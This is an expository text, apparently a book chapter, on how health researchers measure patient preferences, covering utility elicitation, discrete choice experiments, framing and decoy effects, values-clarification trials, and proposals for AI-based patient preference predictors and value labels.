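The patient's 0.85 on the standard gamble favours treatment A. Her 0.70 on the time trade-off gives A an expected utility of only 0.56, which favours B. She may not have made a mistake, because each answer also reflects her attitude to what she was trading. *Overcoming inherent problems of preference-based techniques for measuring health benefits* notes that the standard gamble incorporates attitudes to risk, while the time trade-off involves no risk. Time trade-off answers depend instead on attitudes to time.

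Her preference for earlier years could explain the whole difference. Suppose each year of life is worth 15% less to her than the year before it. Seven healthy years are then worth about 85% as much to her as ten. Dividing 7 by 10 treats every year as equally valuable and gives too low a utility. In the standard gamble, both the certain option and the good result last ten years, so her preference for earlier years affects both equally and cancels out. If this is the explanation, 0.85 is correct and she should have A.

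But her response to probabilities could explain it just as well. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) describe their prospect theory, in which people multiply the value of an outcome by a decision weight that may be higher or lower than the outcome's stated probability. If the patient gives an 85% chance of full health a weight of 0.70, she will be indifferent at 85% even though life with the side effects is worth 0.70 to her. In that case the time trade-off is correct, and she should have B.

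Her two answers fit both explanations, so repeating the questions won't show which is correct. An interviewer could ask about gambles with other prizes, or whether she would rather have a good year now or later. Defenders of the standard gamble may reply that treatment is risky, so a patient's attitude to risk should count. That seems right if she has thought about the danger and wants to avoid it, but less so if an 85% chance just feels smaller to her than it is.

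Few hospitals have time for such interviews. Yu and colleagues explain that researchers commonly use questionnaires such as the EQ-5D, which converts a description of someone's health into a score based on population surveys. If the average score for these side effects is 0.85 and the patient's own utility is 0.70, a clinician who relies on the average will recommend A when the patient would be better off with B. Yu and colleagues see this as a question of individual autonomy.

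### Building a discrete choice experiment

A rating scale, standard gamble or time trade-off produces a single number for a whole state of health, but a hospital designing a new service usually wants to know which features matter and how patients would trade one against another. To find out, researchers use a discrete choice experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between options described by a few attributes. *When outcome is a balance*, which compares ways of measuring women's preferences about inducing labour, traces the method to marketing research. The method has spread quickly in medicine, and in *Application of Discrete Choice Experiment in Health Care*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) counted 1,562 articles published by December 2020.

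Researchers start by choosing the attributes and the levels each can take. *Using discrete choice experiments to measure preferences for hard to observe choice attributes* (van den Broek-Altenburg and Atherly, 2020) describes a hypothetical health system that wants to move diagnostic scans out of its main hospital to a mobile unit or a kiosk. The attributes include opening hours, the wait for an appointment, distance, cost to the patient and online scheduling. Distance has four levels, from 10 to 400 miles, and online scheduling has two, yes and no.

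The levels should cover the range that matters to patients, since a badly chosen range can bias the estimates. For example, if every option cost between $0 and $5, the experiment would reveal little about how patients view a $500 bill. Some levels may also be so bad that people reject an option without looking at anything else, but under the usual formula, some other benefit could make up for even those levels.

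Next, the researchers combine the levels into options and the options into menus. An experiment with four attributes at three levels and one at two levels has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 162 options. van den Broek-Altenburg and Atherly say these can form more than a million menus of three. Counting each set of three once gives 695,520, which is still far too many to ask about.

Many of these menus would be useless. If one treatment offers more months, less burden and a lower price than the other, nearly everybody will pick it, so researchers won't learn what trade-offs patients would make. They exclude menus with such a dominant option, along with combinations no hospital could provide. They can draw a random sample from the rest, but many prefer an "efficient" design, in which software selects the menus expected to give the most precise estimates.

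To do this, the software needs a guess at the weights the experiment is supposed to measure. Researchers might base the guess on earlier publications or clinical experience. Van den Broek-Altenburg and Atherly give the examples of −0.018 for waiting time and 0.50 for online scheduling. A wrong guess can waste questions on menus where nearly everyone gives the same answer, though it doesn't by itself bias the results. In one of the paper's examples, a design with 12 questions requires 750 respondents. If there are too many questions for one person, researchers divide them into blocks and randomly assign each respondent to one.

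### From answers to weights

Suppose the hospital uses three attributes: months gained, treatment burden on a ten-point scale, and place of care. One of its questions might look like this.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Months gained | 6 | 3 |
| Treatment burden (0–10) | 4 | 2 |
| Place of care | Hospital | Home |

The hospital's earlier log gave only one equation for two weights. An experiment gets more equations by varying the menu. Say that the hospital first offers everyone two treatments in hospital, one of which gains two more months but adds four points of burden, and 50% pick it. Under the logit choice rule with β = 1, an even split means that the utilities are equal, so two months are worth four points. On another menu, also with both treatments in hospital, one option gains three more months and adds two points of burden, and 69% pick it. A share of 69% corresponds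 to a utility gap of 0.8. Writing the burden weight as a positive number to subtract, as before, gives two equations:

2w1 − 4w2 = 0

3w1 − 2w2 = 0.8

Their only solution is w1 = 0.4 and w2 = 0.2. Published experiments usually report the burden weight as −0.2, because extra burden lowers utility.

The question in the table has the same differences in months and burden as the second menu, but treatment 2 now takes place at home. If 57% pick treatment 1, the utility gap has fallen from 0.8 to about 0.3, so care at home is worth about 0.5.

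In a real experiment, the shares rarely fit the equations exactly, and there are many more menus than weights, so researchers use maximum likelihood. For any set of weights, the logit rule gives a probability for each recorded answer, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole data set. Software searches for the weights that maximize this product. For example, weights of (0.4, 0) make the data less probable than weights of (0.4, −0.2) because they predict 69% for the first menu instead of the observed 50%.

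The results are easiest to read as ratios. A month has a weight of 0.4 and a point of burden has a weight of −0.2, so one month offsets two points. Being at home, at 0.5, is worth as much as one and a quarter months. If the experiment includes the price of treatment, dividing by the weight of a dollar converts each weight into a dollar amount. The weights also depend on how consistently people answer. If β were 2, the estimated weights would be 0.8 and −0.4 for people with the same values, but one month would still offset two points.

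The formula assumes that the fourth month is worth as much as the fortieth and that utilities add up. A patient who would accept a heavy burden only if she could be at home doesn't fit it, unless the researchers add a term for the combination. The basic weights also don't show whether everyone agrees. A mixed logit model can help show this, because it assumes that the weights vary across the population and estimates their distribution. Because each person answers several questions, the model can also estimate weights for individuals, although a dozen answers won't make these very precise.

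Mixed logit also loosens independence of irrelevant alternatives, the logit rule's assumption that a third option doesn't change the relative odds of choosing the other two. Van den Broek-Altenburg and Atherly suggest that the design of a discrete choice experiment already deals with this assumption, because attribute levels describe the alternatives. That seems too optimistic, because a menu can still include two nearly identical treatments, such as treatment A from two manufacturers.

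### What the experiment leaves out

The researchers choose which attributes to include, how far each can vary and which combinations are plausible. Van den Broek-Altenburg and Atherly acknowledge that parking may matter to patients, although it isn't on their list of attributes. The wait for test results is on the list but not in their sample question, so answers to that question can't show how much the wait matters.

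An omitted attribute can also distort the weights of the others. If the hospital's questions don't mention where care takes place, some people may assume that a treatment with little burden happens at home. The estimated weight for burden then includes part of their wish to be at home, so the hospital will overestimate how much they value a low-burden treatment on the ward.

Someone who would refuse both treatments must still pick one, unless the researchers add an opt-out or the person's current care as an option. Someone who can't decide must also pick one. The model treats hesitation as noise, so if many people hesitate, all the weights shrink towards 0. Researchers can't tell from small weights alone whether people found the questions hard or didn't care much about the answers.

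In best–worst scaling, people pick the best and the worst item from a list. Suppose a patient is shown pain, fatigue, hair loss and a long hospital stay, and picks hair loss as the easiest to bear and pain as the hardest. These two picks settle five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only fatigue against the hospital stay. Picking only the best would settle three. According to Wang and colleagues, one comparison found no significant difference between the preference weights from the two methods, while best–worst scaling was less tiring and yielded more information. But the researcher still writes the list, and the answers only rank the items on it against each other. A patient who could live with all four problems has to name a worst one, as does a patient who finds all four unbearable.

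### Choosing the attributes with patients

An experiment can't detect a value that its designers left out, so its results depend heavily on the work they do before writing the questions. Two of the most cited publications on discrete choice experiments are a checklist and a report on experimental design by task forces of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics. Wang and colleagues conclude from this literature that interviews and focus groups are very important for finding realistic attributes that respondents understand. Van den Broek-Altenburg and Atherly recommend focus groups with people similar to those who will take the survey, but warn that researchers often report this stage poorly, which leaves readers unable to judge whether anyone looked for missing attributes.

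One of their examples is a study of glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The researchers asked a group of patients how the disease affected their lives, then used the answers to revise existing questionnaires into a description of health with six dimensions. Confident speakers can steer a focus group. Yu and colleagues describe the nominal group technique, in which people write down their thoughts alone, share and discuss them, and then vote. Writing first helps keep unusual concerns from being suppressed in discussion, though the vote can still remove them.

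This work is slow, and researchers have begun to test whether language models can do part of it. In *Advancing the science of qualitative patient preference assessment using large language models*, Grover, Krebs and colleagues (2026) gave an open-source model transcripts of five focus groups in which 28 people with a history of cancer discussed sharing their health data. Human analysts had already identified the main themes and checked their descriptions with participants. Grover and colleagues tried three sets of instructions and measured how much the model's themes overlapped with the published ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median overlap was between 0.46 and 0.64, and the worst set of instructions also led the model to invent findings.

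If the model invents a theme, the hospital wastes an attribute on it, but may learn from later answers that nobody cares about it. Missing a theme is more serious because later answers won't reveal the omission. Grover and colleagues recommend keeping human experts involved. When choosing attributes, it would be sensible for those experts to search the transcripts for themes the model missed, as well as checking the ones it produced.

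### The same treatments in different words

Researchers who have chosen the right attributes must still decide how to describe them. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some participants read how many patients out of 100 would be alive at each stage, while others read how many would have died.

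| Out of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after treatment, 1 year, 5 years | 90, 68, 34 | 100, 77, 22 |
| Dead after treatment, 1 year, 5 years | 10, 32, 66 | 0, 23, 78 |

Both rows contain the same information. Tversky and Kahneman report that 18% of the 247 people who read the survival figures chose radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who read the mortality figures. The effect was no smaller for experienced physicians than for patients. These 583 people were only about half of the participants, which may be why other accounts of the experiment give different percentages. *Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) reports that the overall share choosing surgery fell from 75% to 58%, a smaller change in the same direction.

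A learner that records only "surgery" or "radiation" would treat this change in wording as a difference in values. Under the logit rule with β = 1, it would infer a utility gap of about 1.5 in favor of surgery from the 82% who chose it after reading about survival, but a gap of about 0.24 from the 56% who chose it after reading about deaths.

In Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, cutting the immediate risk of death from 10% to 0% feels like a bigger improvement than raising survival from 90% to 100%. Macchi and Zulato suspected a simpler cause, which is that readers may add together death counts that overlap. The 32 deaths by the end of the first year after surgery include the 10 from the operation, but a reader may calculate 10 + 32 + 66 = 108 deaths for surgery, against 101 for radiation. This makes radiation seem safer in the long run, though fewer of its patients survive for five years.

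They first repeated the original comparison with 150 Italian students and found an even larger effect, with 81% choosing surgery in the survival version and 20% in the mortality version. They then rewrote the figures so that readers could add them correctly, for example "22 more will have died by one year". The effect almost vanished, with 73% choosing surgery in one version and 71% in the other. Each of these groups had only 45 students, too few to rule out a difference of ten or fifteen percentage points.

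A third experiment, with 430 people who all read about deaths, supports the idea that many had misunderstood. About half of those who saw the original figures thought the numbers were wrong, compared with about 11% of those who saw the clearer versions. Among people who chose radiation after reading the original figures, 45% said they did so for its long-term benefit, which it doesn't have.

Arithmetic mistakes can't explain everything. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues also found that surgery became more attractive when they named the treatments instead of leaving them unidentified, and when they gave life expectancies instead of probabilities over time. Naming a treatment may remind people of what they already believe about operations and radiation, so the wording can change which attributes they consider as well as how they read the numbers. A hospital can at least catch the arithmetic mistake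 by asking patients which treatment leaves more people alive after five years before it records their preference.

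## Trials of decision aids and attempts to predict patients' choices

A hospital can use a discrete choice experiment to learn mostly about its patients as a group, but each patient needs help with her own choice. Many hospitals give her a decision aid, a booklet or website that describes the treatments and their likely effects. Some aids include a values clarification exercise, which helps her work out what matters to her before she chooses. Researchers have run dozens of randomised trials of these exercises. Some checked whether people's choices among the listed treatments matched their values, which is a narrower question than whether the list suited them.

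### Exercises for working out what matters

Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021) describe thirteen kinds of exercise in *Clarifying Values*. Several are adapted from methods researchers use to measure utilities. In the simplest exercises, the patient writes down the pros and cons of each treatment or marks on a printed list how much each one matters to her. In a rating exercise, she scores the importance of each attribute, such as months gained or treatment burden. She can rate everything as very important, so some exercises make her rank the attributes or divide a fixed number of points among them.

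In a conjoint task, the patient compares whole treatments, and software works out the weights from her answers, much as in a discrete choice experiment. An adaptive conjoint task uses her earlier answers to select pairs that she will find hard to choose between, so it needs fewer questions.

Multicriteria decision analysis also shows the patient which treatment best fits her answers. Suppose she gives 40% of the weight to months gained, 20% to a low treatment burden and 40% to care at home. The aid scores each treatment out of 10 on all three. Treatment A gets 10 for months, 4 for low burden and 0 for home care, for a total of 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.4 × 0 = 4.8. Treatment B gets 6, 8 and 0, for a total of 4.0, so the aid ranks A as the better fit for her.

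### What the trials found

Witteman and colleagues screened more than 30,000 records and found 33 articles that described trials of 43 methods. In the pooled results, people who had done one of these exercises were 4 percentage points less likely (95% confidence interval 2 to 6) to make a values-incongruent choice, meaning one that conflicts with what they said mattered to them. Multicriteria decision analysis did best on this measure.

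People who did an exercise also had less decisional conflict, a questionnaire measure of how unsure, uninformed or unsupported someone feels. The reduction averaged 0.2 standard deviations, which is usually considered small, and varied a good deal between trials.

Only 11 of the 43 trials supplied the data on congruence. Witteman and colleagues also caution that studies of fairly similar people making hypothetical decisions heavily influenced the main results. The benefit is probably real, but the estimate of four patients in every hundred is uncertain.

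Some exercises changed which treatment patients chose. A 2002 trial by Kennedy and colleagues included 894 women who were choosing a treatment for heavy menstrual bleeding. Those who talked through what mattered to them were less likely to have the more invasive treatment, while information alone made no difference. A trial also needs some way to compare patients' choices with their values, because a changed choice isn't necessarily better.

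### How researchers score congruence

To score congruence, researchers record what each person values, work out which treatment best fits those values, and check whether the person chose it. The score depends on how they do the first two steps, and Witteman and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about whether anyone can measure what matters to people.

They also suggest that multicriteria decision analysis may have done best because the exercise resembles the test used to judge it. The aid calculates which treatment fits the patient's ratings and shows her the result. Researchers then check whether she picked a treatment that fits her ratings. A patient who follows the aid's suggestion will count as congruent even if she filled in the ratings carelessly.

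The score also compares a patient's choice only with the other treatments on the list. Suppose the hospital's third option, monitoring (C), takes place at home and gets 5 for months, 10 for low burden and 10 for home care. With the patient's weights, C totals 8.0 and A totals 4.8. If the hospital offers only A and B and she picks A, she counts as congruent. If it adds C and she still picks A, she counts as incongruent, although neither her values nor treatment A has changed. The hospital could therefore improve its score by offering fewer treatments, since every patient who accepted A would count as congruent if A were the only option.

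A high congruence score therefore can't show that the list was adequate. In this example, her ratings at least give a sign that an option is missing, because she gave 40% of the weight to home care, which neither A nor B provides. But designers have little reason to ask about an attribute on which the listed treatments don't differ, and if they leave out home care, her ratings no longer give that sign. Witteman and colleagues note that exercises with preset attributes may not let users add their own.

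They say one possible aim of the exercises is to help patients think of options that nobody offered at the outset. But they recommend that trials report decisional conflict, the decision itself, congruence and regret, and none of these would directly reveal a missing option. Regret comes closest, but the usual questionnaire asks whether people would make the same choice again, and a patient who wanted to be at home might well say yes because A is still better than B. Researchers could learn more by asking patients what care they hope for before showing them the list, then counting how many name something that isn't on it.

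### More congruence without more clarity

A person can make choices that are more congruent with her values without feeling any clearer about those values. For *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) recruited 282 people in the Netherlands who had, or had previously had, a cancer other than lung cancer. The researchers asked participants to imagine having early-stage lung cancer and choosing between surgery and a precisely targeted form of radiotherapy, with about equal chances of survival. Everyone read the same information. One group then stated a preference without doing an exercise. Before stating a preference, a second group ranked six attributes, and a third compared 12 pairs of unnamed treatments in an adaptive conjoint task. The software showed the third group which attributes mattered most to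 them, but not which treatment fitted best.

The groups did not differ significantly in decisional conflict or in how clear they felt about their values. Average clarity was already 82 out of 100 in the group without an exercise, so there was little room for improvement. But people who did the conjoint task were more likely to prefer the treatment that matched their answers. The odds of a congruent preference were 0.42 times as high in the group without an exercise as in the conjoint group.

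Yılmaz and colleagues devised this measure after collecting the data and scored the groups differently. For the conjoint group, they based the expected treatment on the attribute with the highest estimated utility. For the other two, they used the attribute that people ranked first, or second if survival came first. But a person may rank certainty of success first and still be unwilling to give up much for it. We can't tell from this trial whether the conjoint task helped people choose in line with their values or just predicted their preferences better than a ranking does.

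The task seems to have changed some preferences. On a scale from 0 for surgery to 10 for radiotherapy, the average was 6.3 without an exercise and 5.0 after the conjoint task. One sentence in the paper describes this as a shift towards radiotherapy, but the averages and the paper's discussion indicate a shift towards surgery. Yılmaz and colleagues suggest that comparing the pairs may have made people notice surgery's main advantage, greater certainty that the treatment has worked. If so, the attributes the designers put into the pairs affected what people wanted as well as what the researchers learned about it.

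### Predicting for patients who cannot choose

These exercises can't help a patient who is unconscious or has advanced dementia. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lacked the capacity to decide when key decisions came up. A surrogate, usually a relative, then has to judge what the patient would have chosen. In tests with hypothetical cases, surrogates get this wrong about a third of the time. An advance directive, in which people write down their wishes while they still can, would help, but many people never write one, and those who do often leave instructions too vague for the decision at hand.

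In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a computer program called a patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, attitudes and experiences, and about the treatments they would want in hypothetical situations. A statistical model would then estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would want. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,169 people, 79% of whom supported using such a program if a car accident left them unable to decide.

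Critics objected that a prediction based on people of the same age and religion ignores the patient's own reasons. A group that now includes Rid and Wendler therefore favours a personalised predictor, known as the P4. Its developers would further train a large language model on the patient's own emails, blog posts and health records, and perhaps her answers to a discrete choice experiment. Relatives and doctors could then ask the model what she would have wanted.

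*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends personalised prediction mainly by comparing it with current practice. Surrogates make mistakes and often find the task very stressful, and some patients have no surrogate. Nobody can be certain what an unconscious person would want, so it seems unfair to demand certainty only from the software. Some critics object that a language model doesn't understand a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that it would still help a family to know whether a grandfather would want treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, even if nobody knew why.

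Earp and colleagues haven't finished a prototype of the P4, but other researchers have built something similar. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Starke and colleagues, presents a model trained on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. Earp and colleagues report that its accuracy reached 70.6%, about the same as typical estimates for surrogates. They call it "P4-like", but Starke and colleagues describe it as a version of the original predictor, which fits its training on a population survey. The accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much people agree about treatment. If 70% of them want the same treatment, a program that always guesses that treatment will be right 70% of the time.

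A deeper problem with all such tests is that a model can match what people said earlier and still be wrong about what they want once they are ill. Researchers usually compare predictions with what healthy, or at least competent, people say about imaginary cases. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*, a review of related models, points out that illness can radically change what people want, and that once a patient has lost capacity there is no true answer to check against. Asking survivors afterwards doesn't solve this, because they know how the treatment turned out. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably.

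### Prediction, retrieval and advance directives

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the personalised predictor fails whether or not the patient's records reveal her wishes. If she once wrote that she never wanted to live on a ventilator, her family should read that message, along with its date and recipient, because training a model on it removes this context. If she wrote nothing relevant, the model will rely on patterns from the general population while sounding like her, and her family may believe that the answer came from her own words.

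The second half of this argument is convincing, but the first half is less so because evidence comes in degrees. A patient may never have mentioned ventilators but may have made fifty remarks about independence, pain and her grandmother's last months. A model might combine these better than an exhausted daughter. Earp and colleagues add that a P4 could explain its predictions, for example by citing an old email about a friend's father who could not speak after a stroke. But language models sometimes invent such details, so the family would still need to see the email.

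Marchegiani proposes software that finds relevant statements and quotes them, sorted by whether they support or oppose a given treatment. The quotations are easier to check than a prediction. They also preserve wishes that go beyond the current decision, if the search finds them. If the doctors ask only about a ventilator, the software may well miss a message in which the patient said she wanted to die at home.

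Funer and Hempeler object to prediction for a different reason. They hold that an advance directive is more than good evidence of what someone would choose, because writing it is an act of choosing. Even a very accurate prediction would carry less moral weight than a directive. Earp and colleagues accept that expressed wishes come first, so the dispute is mostly about where to direct effort. Funer and Hempeler would put at least as much effort into digital tools that help people plan their care in advance as into prediction.

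The two approaches can be combined. Earp and colleagues mention Ballantyne and Style's suggestion that a predictor could draft an advance directive for the patient to correct while she is still able to. She could also add anything the form had left out. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 67 studies of AI and patients' values, which found that many systems predicted preferences but few helped patients reflect on them.

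### What past choices can teach a predictor

Medical records are a convenient source of training data because hospitals already have them. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* describes an early-stage project that uses data from Harborview, a hospital in Seattle. The data include patients' injuries, medical histories and earlier medical choices, but patients made each of those choices from a fixed set of options.

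Suppose 100 patients in a district died on the ward because nobody could get care at home, and 60 of them would have preferred to be at home. A model trained on their records will predict that the next patient will die on the ward. It will be right every time when tested against more records from the same district, but would be right only 40% of the time when tested against what the patients wanted.

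Developers therefore have to decide what the model should predict. On a BMJ blog, a team that planned a tool for resuscitation decisions describes being unable to settle this question. They could train the tool to predict the instruction in a patient's file, the one she would have wanted, or the one she and her doctor would have agreed on after discussing it. The records reliably contain only the first. Even a patient with every option available may choose against her deeper values, and Refolo and colleagues list fear, misunderstanding and pressure from relatives among the causes.

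A patient's own writing depends less on the available options than her medical choices do. She can write to her sister that she wants to die at home whether or not the hospital makes that possible. This gives the P4 an advantage over a model trained only on treatment records. Surveys can also cover home care in districts that lack it, if researchers think to include it. The available options still influence both sources, because people who have never had an option may have stopped wanting it.

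Developers who use treatment records could reduce the problem by storing the options each patient was offered along with her choice, so that the model doesn't count care she was never offered as care she refused.

### Labels for the values in clinical tools

Software that recommends treatments also reflects someone's priorities, which may be those of its developer or of the hospital or insurer that deploys it. In 2026, Goldberg, Balicer and colleagues proposed in the journal *NEJM AI* that clinical AI tools should carry a "Values In the Model" label. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, a summary of the proposal, gives the example of a 60-year-old man with back pain. One tool, set up for a hospital that earns money from each scan, recommends a scan, while an insurer's tool recommends waiting. Doctors could defend either recommendation, so the patient can't tell that money influenced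 it.

To fill in the label, testers would give each tool a set of cases in which values conflict and compare its answers with those of patients, clinicians, insurers and other groups. In one case, a young woman with anorexia refuses food supplements, and her doctors must decide whether to feed her through a tube against her will. Among clinicians, 47% chose to respect her refusal and 53% chose to prevent harm, and 14 language models also disagreed. The label would show, for instance, that a tool's answers usually match those of insurers where most patients would choose differently, without declaring one answer correct.

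In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) ran a small pilot to see what might go on such a label. He gave four language models two cases based on notes about patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. He ran each case once without a stated preference and 12 times with a statement from the patient, such as that quality of life mattered more to her than length of life. The models rated the aggressiveness of their own recommendations from 1 to 5. Without a stated preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0.

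Every model acknowledged the patient's values every time, but the ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points. That is 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift according to the paper's index, though its text also gives a conflicting figure of 3% to 7%. A small shift isn't always a fault, since a model that already recommends cautious treatment needn't change its advice for a cautious patient. The pilot used only two cases and had the models grade themselves, so it mainly shows that a model's claim to have considered a patient's values is poor evidence that it did.

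A label based on test cases would describe how a tool chooses among the treatments in those cases. If the hospital later removed monitoring from the tool's options, the label would stay the same, even though the tool could no longer recommend the treatment some patients would want most. The proposal also calls for logs of how each tool behaves in use and the clinical context. If those logs included the treatments the deployer had removed, a doctor could at least tell the patient what was missing.

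## Experiments that change the menu

A doctor who knows that the hospital has removed monitoring from its tool can tell the patient about it, but she can't easily know whether its absence affected the patient's choice between the two remaining treatments. The logit choice rule implies that removing monitoring doesn't change the odds of choosing one of those treatments over the other. Researchers test this kind of assumption by randomly assigning similar people to different menus. Random assignment should give the groups much the same values on average, so a large difference between their choices probably comes from the menu.

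### Adding an option that nobody wants

In 1982, the marketing researchers Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported that adding an inferior option to a menu can win customers for the option it most resembles. Researchers call this the decoy or attraction effect. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) produced it with three televisions, described by price and a picture-quality rating out of ten. About 60 people chose between two of the televisions, A and B, and another 60 chose from all three.

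| Television | Price | Picture quality | Share on the menu of two | Share on the menu of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $503 | 8.0 | 67% | 42% |
| B | $350 | 5.5 | 33% | 57% |
| C (decoy) | $339 | 3.5 | – | 2% |

Television C costs $11 less than B but has a much worse picture, and only one person chose it. Yet adding C raised B's share from 33% to 57%. The logit rule can't produce such a rise, because under it an extra option always takes some probability from each of the others.

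The decoy would also change what a learner infers about values. A's picture is 2.5 points better than B's and costs $153 more, or about $61 a point. Most people who saw only A and B chose A, but most who also saw C did not. One explanation is that C made $61 a point look expensive, because B is two points better than C and costs $11 more, or $5.50 a point.

In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky described a related pattern, the compromise effect, in which people favour the middle option. When the menu had two cameras, at about $170 and $240, people split evenly between them. With a third camera at about $470 on the menu, 57% took the $240 camera, 22% took the cheapest and 21% the most expensive. Under the logit rule, the two original cameras would have stayed level at about 40% each.

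Like the diner who orders steak after hearing about the snails, some buyers may have learned something from the longer menu, such as that $240 isn't much to pay for a good camera. Their values would not have changed, but a learner would infer that they cared more about features and less about money.

### Photographs instead of ratings

Shops rarely put a number on picture quality, and customers judge it by looking at the screen, so Frederick and colleagues repeated the television study with photographs of high, medium and low quality. The ratings in the table were the average scores that another 80 people had given the photographs. With photographs, the decoy lowered B's share from 53% to 35%, though a drop of that size could be due to chance in groups of 60.

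They then tested both versions on 4,033 web users. After correcting for people who seemed to answer at random, they found that the decoy helped B when quality appeared as a rating and had no effect when it appeared as a photograph. The ratings result depends heavily on the correction, because B's uncorrected share barely changed, from 29% to 28%.

The result was cleaner with gambles. In a study of 791 people, the main choice was between a 73% chance of winning $12 and a 28% chance of winning $33. The decoy was a 28% chance of winning $30. When the chances were shown as numbers, the decoy raised the share choosing the $33 gamble from 21% to 37%. When the chances were shown as shaded areas on a wheel, that share was 34% without the decoy and 35% with it.

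Frederick and colleagues ran 38 studies. Five described every attribute using only numbers, and four of these showed a significant decoy effect. So did two of another five, which added a picture or a verbal description to the numbers. In another 27, people could see, touch or taste at least one attribute or read about it in words, and none of these studies showed the effect. Five of the 27 were attempts to replicate decoy effects that other researchers had published for realistic products. For the last study, the researchers removed the quality ratings from an earlier experiment and kept only its verbal descriptions, and the decoy again had no effect.

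Some of the studies with realistic products had fewer than 100 participants, too few to rule out a modest effect. But the decoy raised the share of the option it resembled in only three of 19 comparisons involving fruit, hotel rooms, jelly beans and similar goods, and never by more than five percentage points. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reports 11 reliable effects in 91 attempts with 23 kinds of product.

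Huber, Payne and Puto replied the same year that nobody should expect a decoy to work everywhere. It may fail if people already strongly prefer one of the main options, can't easily see that the decoy is worse, differ in how they weigh the attributes, or find the decoy especially attractive or repellent. The last condition fits the one significant reversal that Frederick and colleagues found. Volvic's share fell from 70% to 52% when they used a brand called Duck Fart Spring Water as its decoy.

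The reply is less convincing for the gambles. Almost nobody chose the $30 gamble in either version, which suggests that people looking at the wheels also saw that it was worse than the $33 one. If the reply is right, the decoy effect is still real, but a small change in presentation can remove it. Spektor and colleagues even reversed it in 2018 by changing the display's layout.

The format of a hospital's menu therefore affects whether decoys work. A patient who visits two wards is unlikely to respond to a decoy, but decoys have worked best on menus like a screen that compares treatments by months gained and points of burden. If the hospital adds an older version of treatment A that gains four months instead of five and has a burden of seven instead of six, hardly anyone should pick it, but more patients may pick A. Designers of discrete choice experiments partly avoid this problem when they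 exclude menus with a dominant option, but a hospital that lists every treatment it provides doesn't filter its menu this way.

### When a second drug leads to no drug

Doctors' choices also depend on the menu. Donald Redelmeier and Eldar Shafir (1995) asked 287 family doctors in Ontario about a man with hip pain from osteoarthritis. The doctors were about to refer him to a surgeon and could also start him on a painkiller. In the version of the case with one suitable drug he hadn't tried, 72% of doctors prescribed it, but in the version with two, only 53% prescribed either.

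The logit rule predicts the opposite. If the two drugs are equally good, the rule and the first result together imply that 84% of doctors would prescribe one of them. Redelmeier and Shafir suggested that some doctors avoided choosing between the drugs because it was difficult. A doctor may have a good reason to prescribe a drug but no good reason to pick one over the other.

Janet Schwartz and Gretchen Chapman (1999) tested decoys on doctors training in internal medicine. In written cases, adding a drug that resembled one of the two original drugs but was plainly worse made the doctors more likely to choose that original drug. Both experiments show that extra options can influence people with medical training, but they used imaginary patients, so they don't measure how often extra drugs change real prescriptions.

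### Letting people choose neither

The Ontario doctors could decline to prescribe, but many surveys make people choose one of the alternatives. *Methodology to derive preference for health screening programmes using discrete choice experiments* (Brain, Jadambaa and Kularatna, 2022) reviewed 27 experiments, nearly all on cancer screening. Twelve had no opt-out, although people can normally refuse screening.

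Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments*, surveyed 781 Dutch patients with type 2 diabetes. Each patient compared pairs of lifestyle programmes that varied in diet plan, exercise schedule, coaching group size, expected weight loss and cost. Everyone answered nine tasks that forced a choice and the same nine with "none" as a third option. Some patients did the forced tasks first, and others did them second.

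When patients could decline, an average of 54% chose a programme, and 21.4% declined in all nine tasks. A hospital planning a programme from the forced answers alone would not learn that nearly half of these patients might stay away. The share choosing a programme is probably lower among diabetes patients in general, because fewer than a third of those who received the questionnaire returned it, and patients with no interest in such programmes had less reason to do so.

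The estimated values changed much less. In both sets of answers, cost mattered most, followed by weight loss, the size of the coaching group and the exercise schedule. The weight for losing ten more kilograms was 0.75 in the forced tasks and 0.76 with the opt-out. Dividing each weight by the weight for cost gives the amount patients would pay per year for that feature.

| Improvement | Forced choice | With opt-out |
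|---|---|---|
| 10 kg more expected weight loss | €77 | €98 |
| Individual coaching instead of groups of ten | €114 | €134 |
| General exercise schedule instead of a flexible one | €44 | €19 |

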